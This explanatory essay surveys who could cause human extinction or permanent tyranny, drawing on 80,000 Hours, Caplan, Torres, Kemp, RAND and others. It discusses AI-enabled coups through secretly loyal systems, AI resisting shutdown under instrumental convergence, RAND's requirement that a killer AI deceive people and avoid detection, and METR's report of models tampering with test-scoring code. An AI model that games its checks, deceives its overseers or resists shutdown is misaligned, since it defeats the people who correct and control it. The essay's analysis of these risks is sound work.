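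Many rulers have wanted to live longer. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, repeats some examples from the philosopher William MacAskill. Kim Il-Sung, North Korea's founder, put public money into longevity research and received blood transfusions from young Koreans. Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan spent millions on life extension, and the work reportedly produced a yogurt drink. But this wish is very common, and neither example shows that the ruler cared what kind of government would exist a thousand years later.

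David Althaus and Tobias Baumann look at personality instead of ideology in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020). They worry about people who score high on Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism, traits they think Hitler, Stalin and Mao probably had. Ruthlessness and a talent for deceit can help a person gain power, and also make them more likely to use it cruelly. But diagnosing dead dictators from biographies is unreliable, and a list of the worst rulers leaves out any ruthless politicians who left office when their terms ended. The worry seems strongest where one person can hold power alone. A malevolent president who has to face courts, elections and a disobedient civil service may do great harm for some years without causing permanent stagnation.

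### Religious and political programmes

Torres also lists some religious programmes. One of al-Qaeda's ultimate goals is to impose Sharia, or Islamic religious law, on the whole world, which Torres says would destroy democracy, free speech and open scientific inquiry. Torres attributes the same aim to Islamists who reject violence, and estimates that they make up roughly 7 per cent of Muslims. "Dominionist" Christians in the United States believe that God commands Christians to control society and govern it by biblical law. Torres warns that they too could cause a stagnation catastrophe if they ran a state that was powerful and global enough.

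The evidence for this is thin. Torres shows that some people have these aims, but not that any of them could gain control of the world or make their rule permanent. Communist governments came much closer. According to 80,000 Hours, about a third of the world's people lived under communist regimes in the mid-1980s, and communist rulers had wanted a global communist state. Most of those regimes have since fallen or changed a great deal. If a movement with that many subjects and thousands of nuclear weapons couldn't make its rule permanent, it is hard to see why dominionism belongs on a list of existential threats.

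Torres's account is also vague about how bad life would have to become. Countries that apply some form of religious law today differ greatly, and many have universities, hospitals and growing economies. Losing the vote and the freedom to speak would be a grave harm, but Torres compares a stagnation catastrophe to North Korea and the Paleolithic. A worldwide theocracy that permanently ended open inquiry might well qualify, but a world where most voters chose religious laws and could later repeal them would not.

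Getting this wrong would do harm, because seven per cent of roughly 1.8 billion Muslims is about 125 million people, and by Torres's own description they are not jihadists. Supporters of almost any universal creed, including liberal democracy, hope that it will spread everywhere and last. The test should be whether people living under the creed could change their minds. By that test the Islamic State is a more serious example than the others, because it conquered territory and killed people who tried to leave or resist. However, it had lost that territory by 2019.

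### What has brought tyrannies down

A totalitarian regime demands the population's complete subservience to the state. In extracts from a draft chapter on Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan notes that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years. The Soviet state killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Chinese people resumed relatively normal lives after Mao. Caplan asks whether totalitarianism is inherently short-lived or whether this was a lucky accident. If it is inherently short-lived, it probably isn't a global catastrophic risk, but if this was luck, later dictators could learn from the failures.

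Caplan's explanation is mostly about succession. A totalitarian regime lasts only if each new generation of leaders believes in it, but future leaders can see that people in other countries live better, and this demoralizes them. A regime could shut out foreign influences, but then it would fall dangerously behind its rivals. He concludes that totalitarian states face this dilemma for as long as non-totalitarian states exist.

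North Korea is an awkward case for Caplan. The Kim family has ruled since 1948 and has twice passed power from father to son, next door to a much richer and freer South Korea. The country has fallen far behind, as he would predict, but so far this hasn't brought the regime down. The dilemma seems to weaken totalitarian states more reliably than it ends them.

*Outside rivals* can also end a tyranny directly. 80,000 Hours notes that foreign armies defeated Nazi Germany, Mussolini's Italy, imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge, who had murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years.

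*Revolt* is probably a weaker check on dictators than people suppose. The economist Ludwig von Mises held that dictators have to follow public opinion or their subjects will overthrow them. Caplan (2007) argues in *Mises’ democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem* that Mises seriously overestimated how much the threat of revolution disciplines dictators. One reason is that people may stay at home even when most of them hate their ruler, because whoever protests first takes most of the risk.

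A revolt is much more likely to succeed if there is *defection*, meaning that soldiers, police or officials stop obeying the ruler. 80,000 Hours notes that military leaders have sometimes resisted orders they thought unjust or tyrannical. Because no dictator can hold down a country alone, a ruler has to keep a fairly large number of armed people content, even if everyone else is miserable.

### How AI could remove each check

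Defection by a ruler's own supporters is perhaps the easiest check to imagine losing. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that people seizing power have always needed many others to cooperate, and that sufficiently capable AI systems could do the work instead. If those systems followed every order, whoever controlled them would not need to keep anyone content. A head of state might replace officials and soldiers with systems that are openly loyal to one person. A developer might build a secret loyalty into a system, and it would remain when a government or army adopted that system. Or a small group might have sole access to AI much better than anyone else's at planning, cyber operations and weapons development.

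Countries recover from coups today, but a coup of this kind could lead to permanent stagnation because the same loyal systems could then protect the new ruler from the next coup. This assumes that the systems really are loyal. If a dictator arms systems that turn out to have other goals, they could endanger everyone, including the dictator.

AI could help a regime suppress revolt by detecting it early. Software could monitor a whole population's messages and movements, far more than secret police could read or watch themselves, and better lie detection might expose people who only pretend to be loyal. An earlier version of the 80,000 Hours profile quotes Toby Ord's reply that technology has also given rebels new tools, such as the internet and encrypted messages. Ord thinks the balance might hold or even shift toward freedom, but sees a credible chance that it shifts toward control. Much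 probably depends on who has the better systems. Encryption won't help conspirators much if the state can detect the conspiracy from their behaviour.

To remove outside rivals, a state would need a lead over all other states combined. If AI sped up research, it might turn a small initial lead into a large advantage in weapons. The leading state might then be able to dominate its rivals with threats alone. It would also escape Caplan's dilemma. With no freer and richer country left, future leaders would have nothing to compare their own country with, and the regime could stagnate without falling behind anyone.

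The remaining obstacle is succession. Life extension would postpone it, but a ruler might try to avoid it altogether by leaving an AI system in charge. 80,000 Hours describes how such a system could control the army, the police and the computer networks after the ruler's death and keep pursuing the ruler's goals. Having many copies of the system and using digital error correction would prevent those goals from drifting.

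*Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the fullest case that someone could impose permanent stagnation. Human institutions drift because their members die and their successors interpret the founding documents differently. The paper argues that an AI system could preserve a detailed specification of its goals exactly, and that its operators could consult the original in any dispute about its meaning. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up an institution on this basis and gave it the means to defend itself, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it could pursue its goals for at least millions of years.

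Error correction is well understood, so it seems fairly safe to claim that someone could store a set of goals unchanged for a very long time. It is less certain that a system could keep applying those goals competently to situations nobody foresaw. Before the 2022 report was written, Holden Karnofsky, who had argued that AI might make this the most important century in history, identified lock-in as a weak point in his own case. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and said that its main technical support was informal notes by Riedel. The 2022 report supplies much of the missing argument, but no one can test its claims about millions of years.

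### How likely is a permanent tyranny?

No state has come close to ruling the world. According to 80,000 Hours, the British Empire at its peak held about a quarter of the world's land and people, and the Mongols ruled about 30 per cent of the people. A would-be permanent ruler would need all four checks to fail and keep failing. That ruler would have to control far more of the world than these empires did, against countries with strong reasons to resist, and then foresee or suppress every later development that might weaken the regime.

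80,000 Hours makes a rough estimate of this risk for about the next century. It gives a 25 per cent chance that technology makes entrenchment possible, a 25 per cent chance that someone then tries, and a 5 per cent chance that they succeed. The product is about 0.3 per cent. Doubling all three guesses would raise it to 2.5 per cent, so the result mainly reflects how unlikely 80,000 Hours considers each step. The 5 per cent is low partly because 80,000 Hours expects the rest of the world to fight back, but people may be less inclined to do so if they hear that the danger is negligible.

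Econlib (2008) quotes Caplan's finished chapter, which puts the chance at 5 per cent that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. Caplan admits that this is partly guesswork. The two estimates are closer than they look, because a 0.3 per cent risk in each of ten centuries would add up to about 3 per cent. Caplan also counts any regime that lasts a thousand years, while 80,000 Hours means one that entrenches itself indefinitely. 80,000 Hours also reports Caplan's estimates under particular conditions.

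| Condition over the next thousand years | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| No condition | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with reproductive freedom | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |

The number of countries makes by far the largest difference, a factor of 250. But some of that difference may arise because a totalitarian state could conquer all the others and leave only one country, so the 25 per cent figure doesn't measure how dangerous it would be for democracies to unite voluntarily.

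A regime need not last forever to cause a stagnation catastrophe. In another passage that 80,000 Hours quotes, Ord says the test is whether entering the regime closes off almost all of humanity's potential. He counts it as a dark age if that potential is fully intact when the regime ends, and as an existential catastrophe if the regime lasts until something else destroys humanity or leaves humanity much more likely to collapse than to recover. A stagnation catastrophe is therefore somewhat less far-fetched than it would be if a government had to survive for millions of years, although no totalitarian state has come close to lasting even a thousand.

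### Wide access or narrow control

Wide access to powerful AI would help people like Kaczynski, who wanted to change the whole world but could attack only one person at a time. Narrow control of it would help a would-be dictator, who needs to be stronger than everyone else. A policy that reduces one danger can therefore add to the other. Publishing a model's parameters makes it harder for one group to monopolize the model, but also gives it to everyone who would like to wreck civilization. Keeping the best systems inside a few well-guarded companies or ministries makes them harder for such people to get, but easier for one group to monopolize.

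Before open-weight models were a concern, Caplan warned on Econlib that "overblown doomsday worries" might become the rationale for a world government, which might then turn totalitarian. He thinks people facing a supposed emergency tend to underrate moderation and inaction. 80,000 Hours accepts the danger but thinks global problems might need international institutions with strong enforcement powers. It imagines shared institutions that monitor where companies and states are developing advanced AI, and technology for shutting systems down remotely. That power could stop a terrorist or a rogue state, but whoever captured the institution could use it to disable every AI system except their own.

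If Caplan is right that uniting all countries would raise the risk of a thousand-year tyranny from 0.1 to 25 per cent, and if that tyranny would be as bad as extinction, unification would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 25 percentage points over the same period to offset this. Few people think the risk from terrorists alone is that high. A treaty that left countries independent would need to lower the risk of extinction by much less. Someone who believes that voluntary unification is safer than Caplan's number suggests, or that the risk of extinction without it is very high, could reasonably conclude that unification is worth the risk.

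The two dangers don't always trade off against each other, though. Making a model public doesn't make its users equally powerful, because a government with vast data centres can run millions of copies where a private person can run one. Wide access could therefore help a lone attacker without doing much to restrain a dictator. Access can also be narrow without putting one person in charge. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend sharing powerful capabilities among several parties who can check one another, which is much narrower than public access. A government might let only a few hundred people use a dangerous system, and require a court, a legislature and a rival agency to agree before any of them did. That arrangement would restrain both the attacker and the dictator, provided that the people guarding the system don't all answer to the same person. It can't work for an open-weight model,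 because its users don't need permission.

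## Which agents could cause either outcome without intending it?

Torres claims that far more agents could cause an existential catastrophe by accident than would choose to cause one. This is almost certainly true, because everyone who controls a sufficiently destructive tool could make a mistake with it, but only a few of them would want to use it on everyone. Whether accidents are also the greater danger depends on how often they happen.

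In the *Bulletin* article, Torres imagines an Earth of 10 billion people, none of whom wants to hurt anyone. Five hundred of them have a doomsday button, and each has a 1 per cent chance per decade of pressing it by accident. That makes an average of five accidental presses per decade, and the chance of at least one is about 99 per cent.

Torres made up the 1 per cent error rate, and the conclusion depends on it. If training and a good safety catch cut each person's error rate to one in a million per decade, the 500 would press the button by accident about once in 2,000 decades. A single omnicidal agent among them would then be much more dangerous than everybody else's carelessness, because a safety catch does little to stop someone who wants to press the button. Accidents are therefore the greater threat where many people handle dangerous tools badly, and deliberate attacks matter relatively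 more as the handling improves. Unlike the button, most real tools also have small accidents, which people can learn from before a large one happens.

The astronomer Martin Rees wrote about the danger of error before Torres did, in *Our Final Century* (2003). *Global Justice and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a panel description from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, says the book makes a strong case that error is at least as troubling as terror. It adds that, according to the book, many scientists worry too little about the safety of their own research.

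### Nuclear-armed states and laboratories

States with nuclear weapons have little reason to want extinction, but some always keep enough of them ready for an enormous war. On September 26, 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Petrov couldn't have launched anything himself, and his superiors might have doubted the warning too, so nobody knows how close this came to causing a war.

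*Financing Our Final Hour* (Kemp, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis that put the odds of an inadvertent nuclear war at 0.9 per cent, excluding deliberate first strikes. The paper doesn't give the period this covers, which matters because 0.9 per cent a year would compound to about 60 per cent over a century.

A false alarm starts a war only if people act on it, so each person in the chain of command has a chance to stop it, but an escaped pathogen can spread without anyone making another decision. In 2014, a laboratory at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) accidentally contaminated a fairly harmless flu sample with a strain of bird flu that had killed 386 people since 2003. It sent the sample to another government laboratory, where researchers noticed the problem because their chickens died. No person caught the disease, but the CDC's senior officials didn't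 hear about the mistake for more than a month. Torres cites this as a sign of what can go wrong even among professionals in closely regulated laboratories.

Torres's other example is weaker. Both of the 2016 pieces suggest that the 2009 swine flu pandemic may have come from a laboratory mistake, but the 2009 virus arose in pigs. A mistake is a more plausible explanation for the 1977 outbreak, when a flu strain almost identical to strains from the early 1950s reappeared. Many scientists suspect that a laboratory or a vaccine trial released it. If they are right, one mistake spread flu around the world, mostly among people too young to have been exposed to it before, though the disease was fairly mild. These cases are evidence that professionals have accidents, but much weaker evidence of how bad the worst accident could be.

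### Amateurs, and attackers who go too far

Amateurs matter mainly because there could be so many of them. If 100,000 amateurs worked with dangerous pathogens, and each had a one-in-10,000 chance per year of a serious release, there would be ten serious releases a year on average. Torres imagines far more amateurs than that, perhaps hundreds of millions of hobbyists handling dangerous microbes with almost no oversight, in a projected world population of 9.3 billion in 2050. That seems far too high, because even 200 million would be more than 2 per cent of everyone alive, and most people with a home laboratory would have no reason to touch anything dangerous. Amateurs would also be less likely to have a second laboratory to notice that something was wrong, which is how the CDC was saved from its own mistake.

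Torres expects the same problem with nanotechnology, robotics and AI as they become more accessible. The problem would be smaller where a tool's makers can build in limits that users can't remove by accident.

Malicious groups can have accidents too. Torres imagines a doomsday cult that releases its weapon by mistake while still preparing for the "big day". The cult would be hiding its work from the authorities, so its members would probably be slow to ask for help or warn anyone.

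A group can also carry out its attack as planned and get a much larger result than it wanted, like Torres's state that launches too many nuclear missiles. Nationalists and most other terrorists need humanity to survive, but that protects the rest of the world only if they can control what they start. An attacker can roughly estimate how far a bomb's damage will reach, but has little control over how far a weapon that spreads by itself will go. Many groups would avoid such weapons for this reason if they understood it. A limited attack might also do unplanned harm by weakening protection against some other danger.

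### Kemp's Agents of Doom

In *Financing Our Final Hour*, Luke Kemp and colleagues argue that a select few often anticipate, develop and fund the great risks of modern societies. They reject the sociologist Ulrich Beck's view that these risks arise from unforeseen and unintended consequences. An oil company that knows its product is heating the planet doesn't want a catastrophe, but it would be odd to call the result an accident. Torres's two categories of terror and error have no obvious place for a company that knowingly puts everyone else at risk for profit.

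Kemp calls these powerful producers of risk the "Agents of Doom". In one line that CSER quotes from him, the source of the danger is always the same: "secretive, unchecked, power". His chapter in *The Era of Global Risk* (2023) is mostly about climate. It reports that ten emitters account for over 75 per cent of all national emissions to date, and that the richest 1 per cent of people produced 15 per cent of emissions between 1990 and 2015. *Financing Our Final Hour* adds some figures for companies:

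- 100 companies account for 71 per cent of industrial greenhouse gas emissions since 1988.
- Fewer than 30 private companies do the work behind the maintenance and development of nuclear weapons systems.
- Companies run 39 of the 72 projects that aim at AI able to match an average adult at economically relevant thinking.

Kemp also claims that these actors prevent other people from reducing the risk. He says that since the 1980s Exxon has used an industry association to coordinate efforts to discredit climate science and stop international climate policy. He finds some hope in the small number of culprits, because governments can target a few dozen organizations more easily than they can change everybody's behaviour.

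The figures support him unevenly. The 71 per cent includes gases released when customers burned the fuel, so the companies share responsibility with many other people. Companies run just over half of the AI projects, but that doesn't show that a few companies control the field. Concentration also isn't dangerous in itself. The United States and Russia hold almost 90 per cent of the world's nuclear weapons, and spreading the same weapons among fifty countries would hardly make the world safer.

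In *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres proposes combining Kemp's approach with the study of omnicidal agents. Torres had been asking who would destroy the world if they could, while Kemp asks who would be most responsible if a global catastrophe had already happened. Torres thinks humanity has to deal with both kinds of agent to get through this century.

Kemp's view explains why huge arsenals and dangerous industries exist, and why they persist for decades after people have pointed out the danger. Torres's list of omnicidal agents can't explain that, because hardly anyone on it has built anything on that scale. But Kemp's view doesn't explain why anyone would use a weapon without gaining profit or power, as an omnicidal agent would. It also gives little reason to worry when powerful organizations lose control of a technology that has become cheap, which is when Torres's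 list matters most.

Kemp's and Torres's views are most compatible when a powerful organization builds a dangerous tool and someone much less powerful later gets hold of it. Stopping either the organization or that person would prevent the resulting catastrophe. The two views can also support opposite policies, since breaking a company's monopoly on a dangerous tool would weaken one of Kemp's agents but might give the tool to one of Torres's.

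Kemp's chapter also describes an extinction that no one wants. In 2075, with the world 4°C warmer, a hurricane hits New York, and NATO responds by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. The spraying raises tensions between countries, and a nuclear war follows. The nuclear winter disables the spraying system, so when the winter ends the survivors face several degrees of warming within decades. Meanwhile, a modified virus has escaped from a laboratory that its staff evacuated in a hurry. The survivors can't rebuild the industry they need, and eventually die out. Kemp calls the scenario speculative, and it depends on a lot of bad luck. He uses it to argue that no single hazard is an existential risk, since a more equal and cooperative world might have survived the same climate.

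*Beyond ‘Error and Terror’* (Jones, 2023) discusses global injustice as another influence on catastrophic risk. The CSER panel placed injustice somewhere between error and terror, because inequality and discrimination affect how people perceive risks, who can respond, and what incentives they have. Inequality could determine whether an accident stays small, even though it is not itself an agent. For example, a country with few hospitals may not notice an outbreak until it has spread.

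### When the most optimistic agent decides

In Kemp's scenario, NATO's members might sincerely believe that spraying would help everyone, so it is neither a slip nor a selfish gamble. Any sufficiently rich country or alliance could spray alone. If enough of them consider it, one will probably be too optimistic and go ahead, even if most judge correctly that it's a bad idea.

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). The *unilateralist's curse* arises when several agents with the same good aims can each take an action that affects everybody, and each acts on its own judgement of whether it would do good. The action goes ahead if even one agent favours it, so the most optimistic agent decides for everybody.

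Suppose five laboratories have made the same discovery and each is deciding whether to publish it. Publishing would do more harm than good, with a net value of −10 on some scale, but the laboratories have to estimate that value. Their estimates are −25, −18, −12, −3 and +8, so their average is exactly right. The four with negative estimates keep quiet, but the fifth publishes, and nobody can make the discovery secret again.

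Adding more laboratories makes this worse, because the highest of ten estimates will usually be further from the truth than the highest of five. If each of ten laboratories independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that publication is safe, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one publishes. If at least six of the ten had to agree first, the chance would fall to about one in 7,000. Real laboratories read the same papers and share many assumptions, so their mistakes aren't independent. That lowers the 65 per cent, but it also makes a majority vote less of a safeguard, since most of the laboratories may be wrong together.

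Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend a "principle of conformity", under which an agent in this position should be less willing to act alone than its own estimate suggests. It could discuss the decision with the others, take a vote, or treat their restraint as evidence that it has missed something. A developer deciding whether to release an open-weight model is in much the same position as the fifth laboratory, because the developer can't recall downloaded copies.

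Waiting for a majority will sometimes delay or prevent publication that would do good, and if every laboratory has a veto, the most pessimistic one decides for all. The principle also works only among people who want roughly the same thing, because an omnicidal agent who heard that nine other laboratories considered a discovery too dangerous to publish would see that as a reason to publish it.

### AI systems as agents

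Torres counts a superintelligent AI system as an agent in its own right, and thinks it is more likely to destroy humanity because humanity is in its way than out of malice.

Torres defines intelligence as the ability to acquire the means to one's ends, whatever those ends are. On that definition, a very intelligent system could have almost any final goal, including one that people would find pointless. Bostrom calls this the *orthogonality thesis*. A common example is a system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

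The second step is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that very different goals give an agent some of the same intermediate aims. More raw materials would help with almost any large project, and so would staying switched on. People use much of the Earth's land, energy and materials, and they might switch the system off. A system that placed no value on human life would therefore have reasons to get rid of people and none to spare them, even if it didn't hate them. People likewise halved the populations of wild vertebrates without hating them, mostly because they wanted farmland, timber and food.

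Giving the system a goal that mentions human welfare doesn't necessarily prevent catastrophe. A system told to eliminate human sadness might kill everyone, since there would be no sadness without humans. Or it might put electrodes in everyone's brain and leave them too blissful to live meaningful lives. People would survive in the second case, so it is closer to a stagnation catastrophe, at least for anyone who considers permanent, helpless bliss a severely reduced condition.

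Both steps are open to doubt. Orthogonality shows that an intelligent system could have a dangerous goal, but it doesn't show how likely developers are to get a goal badly wrong, and they don't choose goals at random. Instrumental convergence is strongest for goals with no natural limit. A system with the goal of making exactly a hundred paperclips would need little wire, though it might still resist being switched off before it finished.

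The system would also have to be able to defeat humanity. Torres argues that it could think far faster than people. At a million times the speed of a human brain, it would get through a year of thought in 31 seconds. But it would still have to wait for factories to build things and for experiments to finish. Torres accepts that it would need tools but suggests it could take over existing ones or make its own.

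Such a catastrophe is hard to classify as terror or error, because the system might kill people deliberately, as a means to something else, without its developers intending it to. For the developers it would be agential error, and they might also be among Kemp's Agents of Doom if they had known the risk and gone ahead.

Torres adds that even a friendly superintelligence could destroy humanity by mistake, because it would be so powerful that a single mistake could be fatal. Torres argues that greater intelligence may not prevent such mistakes, since humans, the most intelligent species on Earth, caused climate change without meaning to. Four months later, in the *Bulletin*, Torres cited studies linking higher general intelligence with fewer accidents, and suggested enhancing people's intelligence to reduce agential error. Both claims could be true if more intelligent agents are more careful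 at any given task but take on more dangerous tasks.

There is now some evidence of AI systems pursuing narrow goals in ways that nobody authorized. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in 2025 that some models had tampered with the code that timed or scored their work in tests, instead of doing the task properly. The tampering is not evidence of any wish to harm humanity.

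## How could one group's act lead to extinction or permanent stagnation?

A single group might one day kill a very large number of people, but it would have great trouble killing the last few thousand, because most of them would be people the attack never reached or who had time to hide from it.

### Why mass killing falls short of extinction

Suppose an attack reaches 99.99 per cent of the 8 billion people alive, and kills all but one in a million of those it reaches. About 8,000 of those people would survive, along with the 800,000 it missed. A deadlier weapon that reached the same people could kill at most the 8,000. To kill the 800,000, the attackers would have to reach remote islands, polar stations, submarines and any community that had closed its borders in time.

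Closing borders can work very well. During the 1918 influenza pandemic, the governor of American Samoa imposed a strict quarantine on arriving ships, and the territory recorded no influenza deaths. In neighbouring Western Samoa, where a ship carrying infected passengers had docked, influenza killed about a fifth of the population. An attacker may surprise everyone once, but billions of people would then try to protect themselves, and governments today can develop treatments and vaccines as well as close borders.

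Isolation has limits, because a polar station would eventually run out of food and fuel if nobody resupplied it. Isolation also gives little protection against anything that makes the whole planet unlivable. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, points out that some past cataclysms might have wiped out humans if they had happened now.

### Three pathways

Kallenborn and Ackerman describe three ways terrorists could cause "existential harm", by which they mean extinction or a global collapse of civilization. They don't require the collapse to be permanent, so some of the events they consider would not be existential catastrophes.

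In an *existential attack*, terrorists try to cause this harm directly. Kallenborn and Ackerman think engineered pathogens are the only existing weapons that terrorists could plausibly use to do so, because a contagious disease spreads without further help. Some experts they cite consider the threat overblown because of persistent technical obstacles, but a study by the US National Academies concluded that people could overcome most of these obstacles in time. Kallenborn and Ackerman also discuss superintelligent AI and self-replicating nanorobots, but they put the immediate risk from both at zero because neither existed in 2023.

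Terrorists could also attack indirectly, by provoking a war with the nuclear weapons states already have. A nuclear bomb in New York would be a catastrophe, but it wouldn't threaten humanity as a whole, and no terrorist group could plausibly acquire enough bombs to do so. The group would have to get nuclear-armed states to fight each other, either by interfering with their command and warning systems or by deceiving their leaders about who had attacked them. Kallenborn and Ackerman consider this unreliable, because it would probably work only during a tense crisis, and only if several people reacted as the terrorists hoped. The plan could fail if one officer doubted a warning, as the Soviet officer Petrov did when he reported his satellites' warning as a false alarm.

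An *existential spoiler* is an attack on humanity's protection against some other danger. Terrorists might sabotage a mission to deflect an asteroid, wreck peace talks between nuclear powers, or remove the safeguards from a superintelligent AI system. A spoiler could in theory cause extinction without directly harming anybody. Ackerman told Stone that spoilers are much more plausible than direct attacks (*Assessing The Risks of Existential Terrorism and AI*, 2023).

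However, sabotage can't add more risk than the protection would have removed. If there were a one-in-100,000 chance this century of an extinction-level asteroid that only one mission could stop, a saboteur certain to succeed would add at most one in 100,000 to the risk of extinction. Pandemics and nuclear crises are much more common than large impacts, so sabotaging the protections against them seems a greater worry. But these protections usually allow a second try. If terrorists disrupted a climate summit, for example, governments could hold another a few weeks later.

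Kallenborn and Ackerman themselves sometimes infer extinction too readily from mass death. They describe 2022 AP7, an asteroid between 1.1 and 2.3 kilometres wide, as large enough to destroy humanity. Elsewhere, they expect an asteroid one or two kilometres wide to kill "a substantial fraction" of people directly and destroy global agriculture, which might well leave survivors.

In the third pathway, *systemic harm*, terrorists could contribute to a global catastrophe without wanting one. Suppose a group kills many people with a pathogen, and governments respond by banning most research in the same field. Years later, scientists might lack the tools to deal with a much worse natural pandemic. Governments might also spend so much money and attention on counterterrorism that they neglect other dangers. Or a government might overreact, for instance by hastily removing the safeguards from a very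 powerful AI system and sending it after the terrorists. In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat*, Kallenborn and Ackerman compare systemic harm to an autoimmune reaction.

They rate each pathway by the motivation and capability it requires, and by how much it depends on circumstances.

| Pathway | Must the group want existential harm? | Capability required | Dependence on circumstances |
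|---|---|---|---|
| Existential attack | Yes | Extraordinary | High where states have to be provoked into war |
| Existential spoiler | Often, though some groups could have narrower reasons | Modest | High |
| Systemic harm | No | Modest may be enough | High |

Capability and luck can partly substitute for each other. A crude assassination might start a war between great powers, but only at a very bad moment. A terrorist nuclear explosion would depend less on timing but be far harder to carry out.

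Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to cause existential harm in the near to medium term, though such harm is theoretically possible. They call the ratings preliminary, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact ratings, because every pathway needs either abilities no terrorist group has had or a coincidence no group can arrange.

### What AI has changed since 2023

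Kallenborn and Ackerman expected that AI might lower the barriers considerably. Some of their other premises look weaker now than they did in 2023.

An AI system can now supply some of the great expertise that attackers would otherwise need themselves, although experiments are needed to measure how much it helps in practice. A lone person would probably still find an attack like this much harder than a group would, but AI agents can do some work that used to require colleagues, and they don't need to share their user's ideology.

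They also wrote about AI mainly as a possible superintelligence. Ackerman told Stone that an AI system able to destroy humanity on its own might arrive in five years, in fifty, or never. But a much less capable system could still help someone plan an attack or deceive a government. Kallenborn and Ackerman mentioned deepfakes as a way to set states against each other, and convincing fakes have since become much cheaper to make.

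The paper may have been too pessimistic about safety standards. It doubted that they would do much good, because terrorists would ignore them. Terrorists can ignore standards if they build a technology themselves or run an open-weight model on their own computers. This is harder if they use a model on a company's servers, because the company can refuse their requests and close their accounts.

AI has not changed how common large asteroids are or whether people live on remote islands. The changes since 2023 are therefore more relevant to whether a small group could kill millions of people than to whether it could kill everyone.

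### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

In 2025, a team at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied how an AI system could use nuclear war, pathogens or deliberate heating of the climate to kill every human. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the lead author, Michael Vermeer, explains that the team asked only whether AI could succeed, not whether it would try.

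The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with *nuclear weapons*. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the explosions wouldn't reach everyone, because people are too numerous and scattered. The fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. If this is right, terrorists who provoked a nuclear war might cause civilization to collapse, but they probably wouldn't cause human extinction.

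The team could not rule out extinction by pathogens. Vermeer thinks lethality might not be the main obstacle, because some communities would isolate themselves and the AI system would still have to find and kill them. The people who kept its power stations and data centres running would also be dying.

Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction even if AI accelerated it, since people could move toward the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them would leave no habitable place on Earth. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that RAND's researchers called this a true extinction threat and a "potential falsification" of their hypothesis, though they found it unclear how AI would be instrumental in it. The scenario is therefore better evidence that extinction is physically possible than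 that AI makes it likely. It would also require an enormous industrial effort hidden from every government, which a small group could hardly manage.

The team concluded that an AI system would fail to cause extinction unless it had all of the following:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection
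- the ability to keep operating after the people who maintain it are gone

The last requirement also creates a problem for human attackers. An omnicidal group has to put no value on its own survival, yet some of its members may have to outlive nearly everyone else to kill the remaining survivors. If the whole group died in its own attack, the weapon would have to reach every survivor without the group's help.

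Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI system with all four properties, perhaps unintentionally. But he also says none of the extinction scenarios could happen by accident, because each would take sustained effort against major obstacles. This limits Torres's claim that far more agents could cause an existential catastrophe by mistake than on purpose. A mistake can kill enormous numbers of people, but extinction would also require finding and killing the survivors. The claim may still hold for stagnation, which can happen even if many people survive.

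The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce such risks, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that a superintelligent system needn't limit itself to the three methods RAND had studied, or kill everyone at once. In 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01 per cent of the country's population of 9 million. The Observatory argued that an AI system that took control of humanity in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any means and at any speed. A commenter on the post objected that this changed the question, since RAND had deliberately limited its study to techniques that could cause extinction.

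The Observatory is right that an AI system wouldn't have to hurry, but Rotterdam is a weak comparison. The Dutch surrendered to an army that had already overrun much of their country, and Allied armies ended the occupation five years later. An AI system would need the whole world to surrender, with no allies left to free it. If the system then kept people in misery permanently, it would have caused a stagnation catastrophe even if it never killed them.

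### Forecasts for engineered pathogens

Nobody has experience of human extinction, so estimates of its probability rest largely on judgement. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which compared the judgements of 80 experts with those of 89 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting near-term events. The participants spent months exchanging arguments in teams. The institute defined extinction as a fall in the world's population below 5,000, and a catastrophe as the death of at least 10 per cent of humanity within five years.

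| Outcome of engineered pathogens by 2100 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 3% | 0.8% |
| Extinction | 1% | 0.01% |

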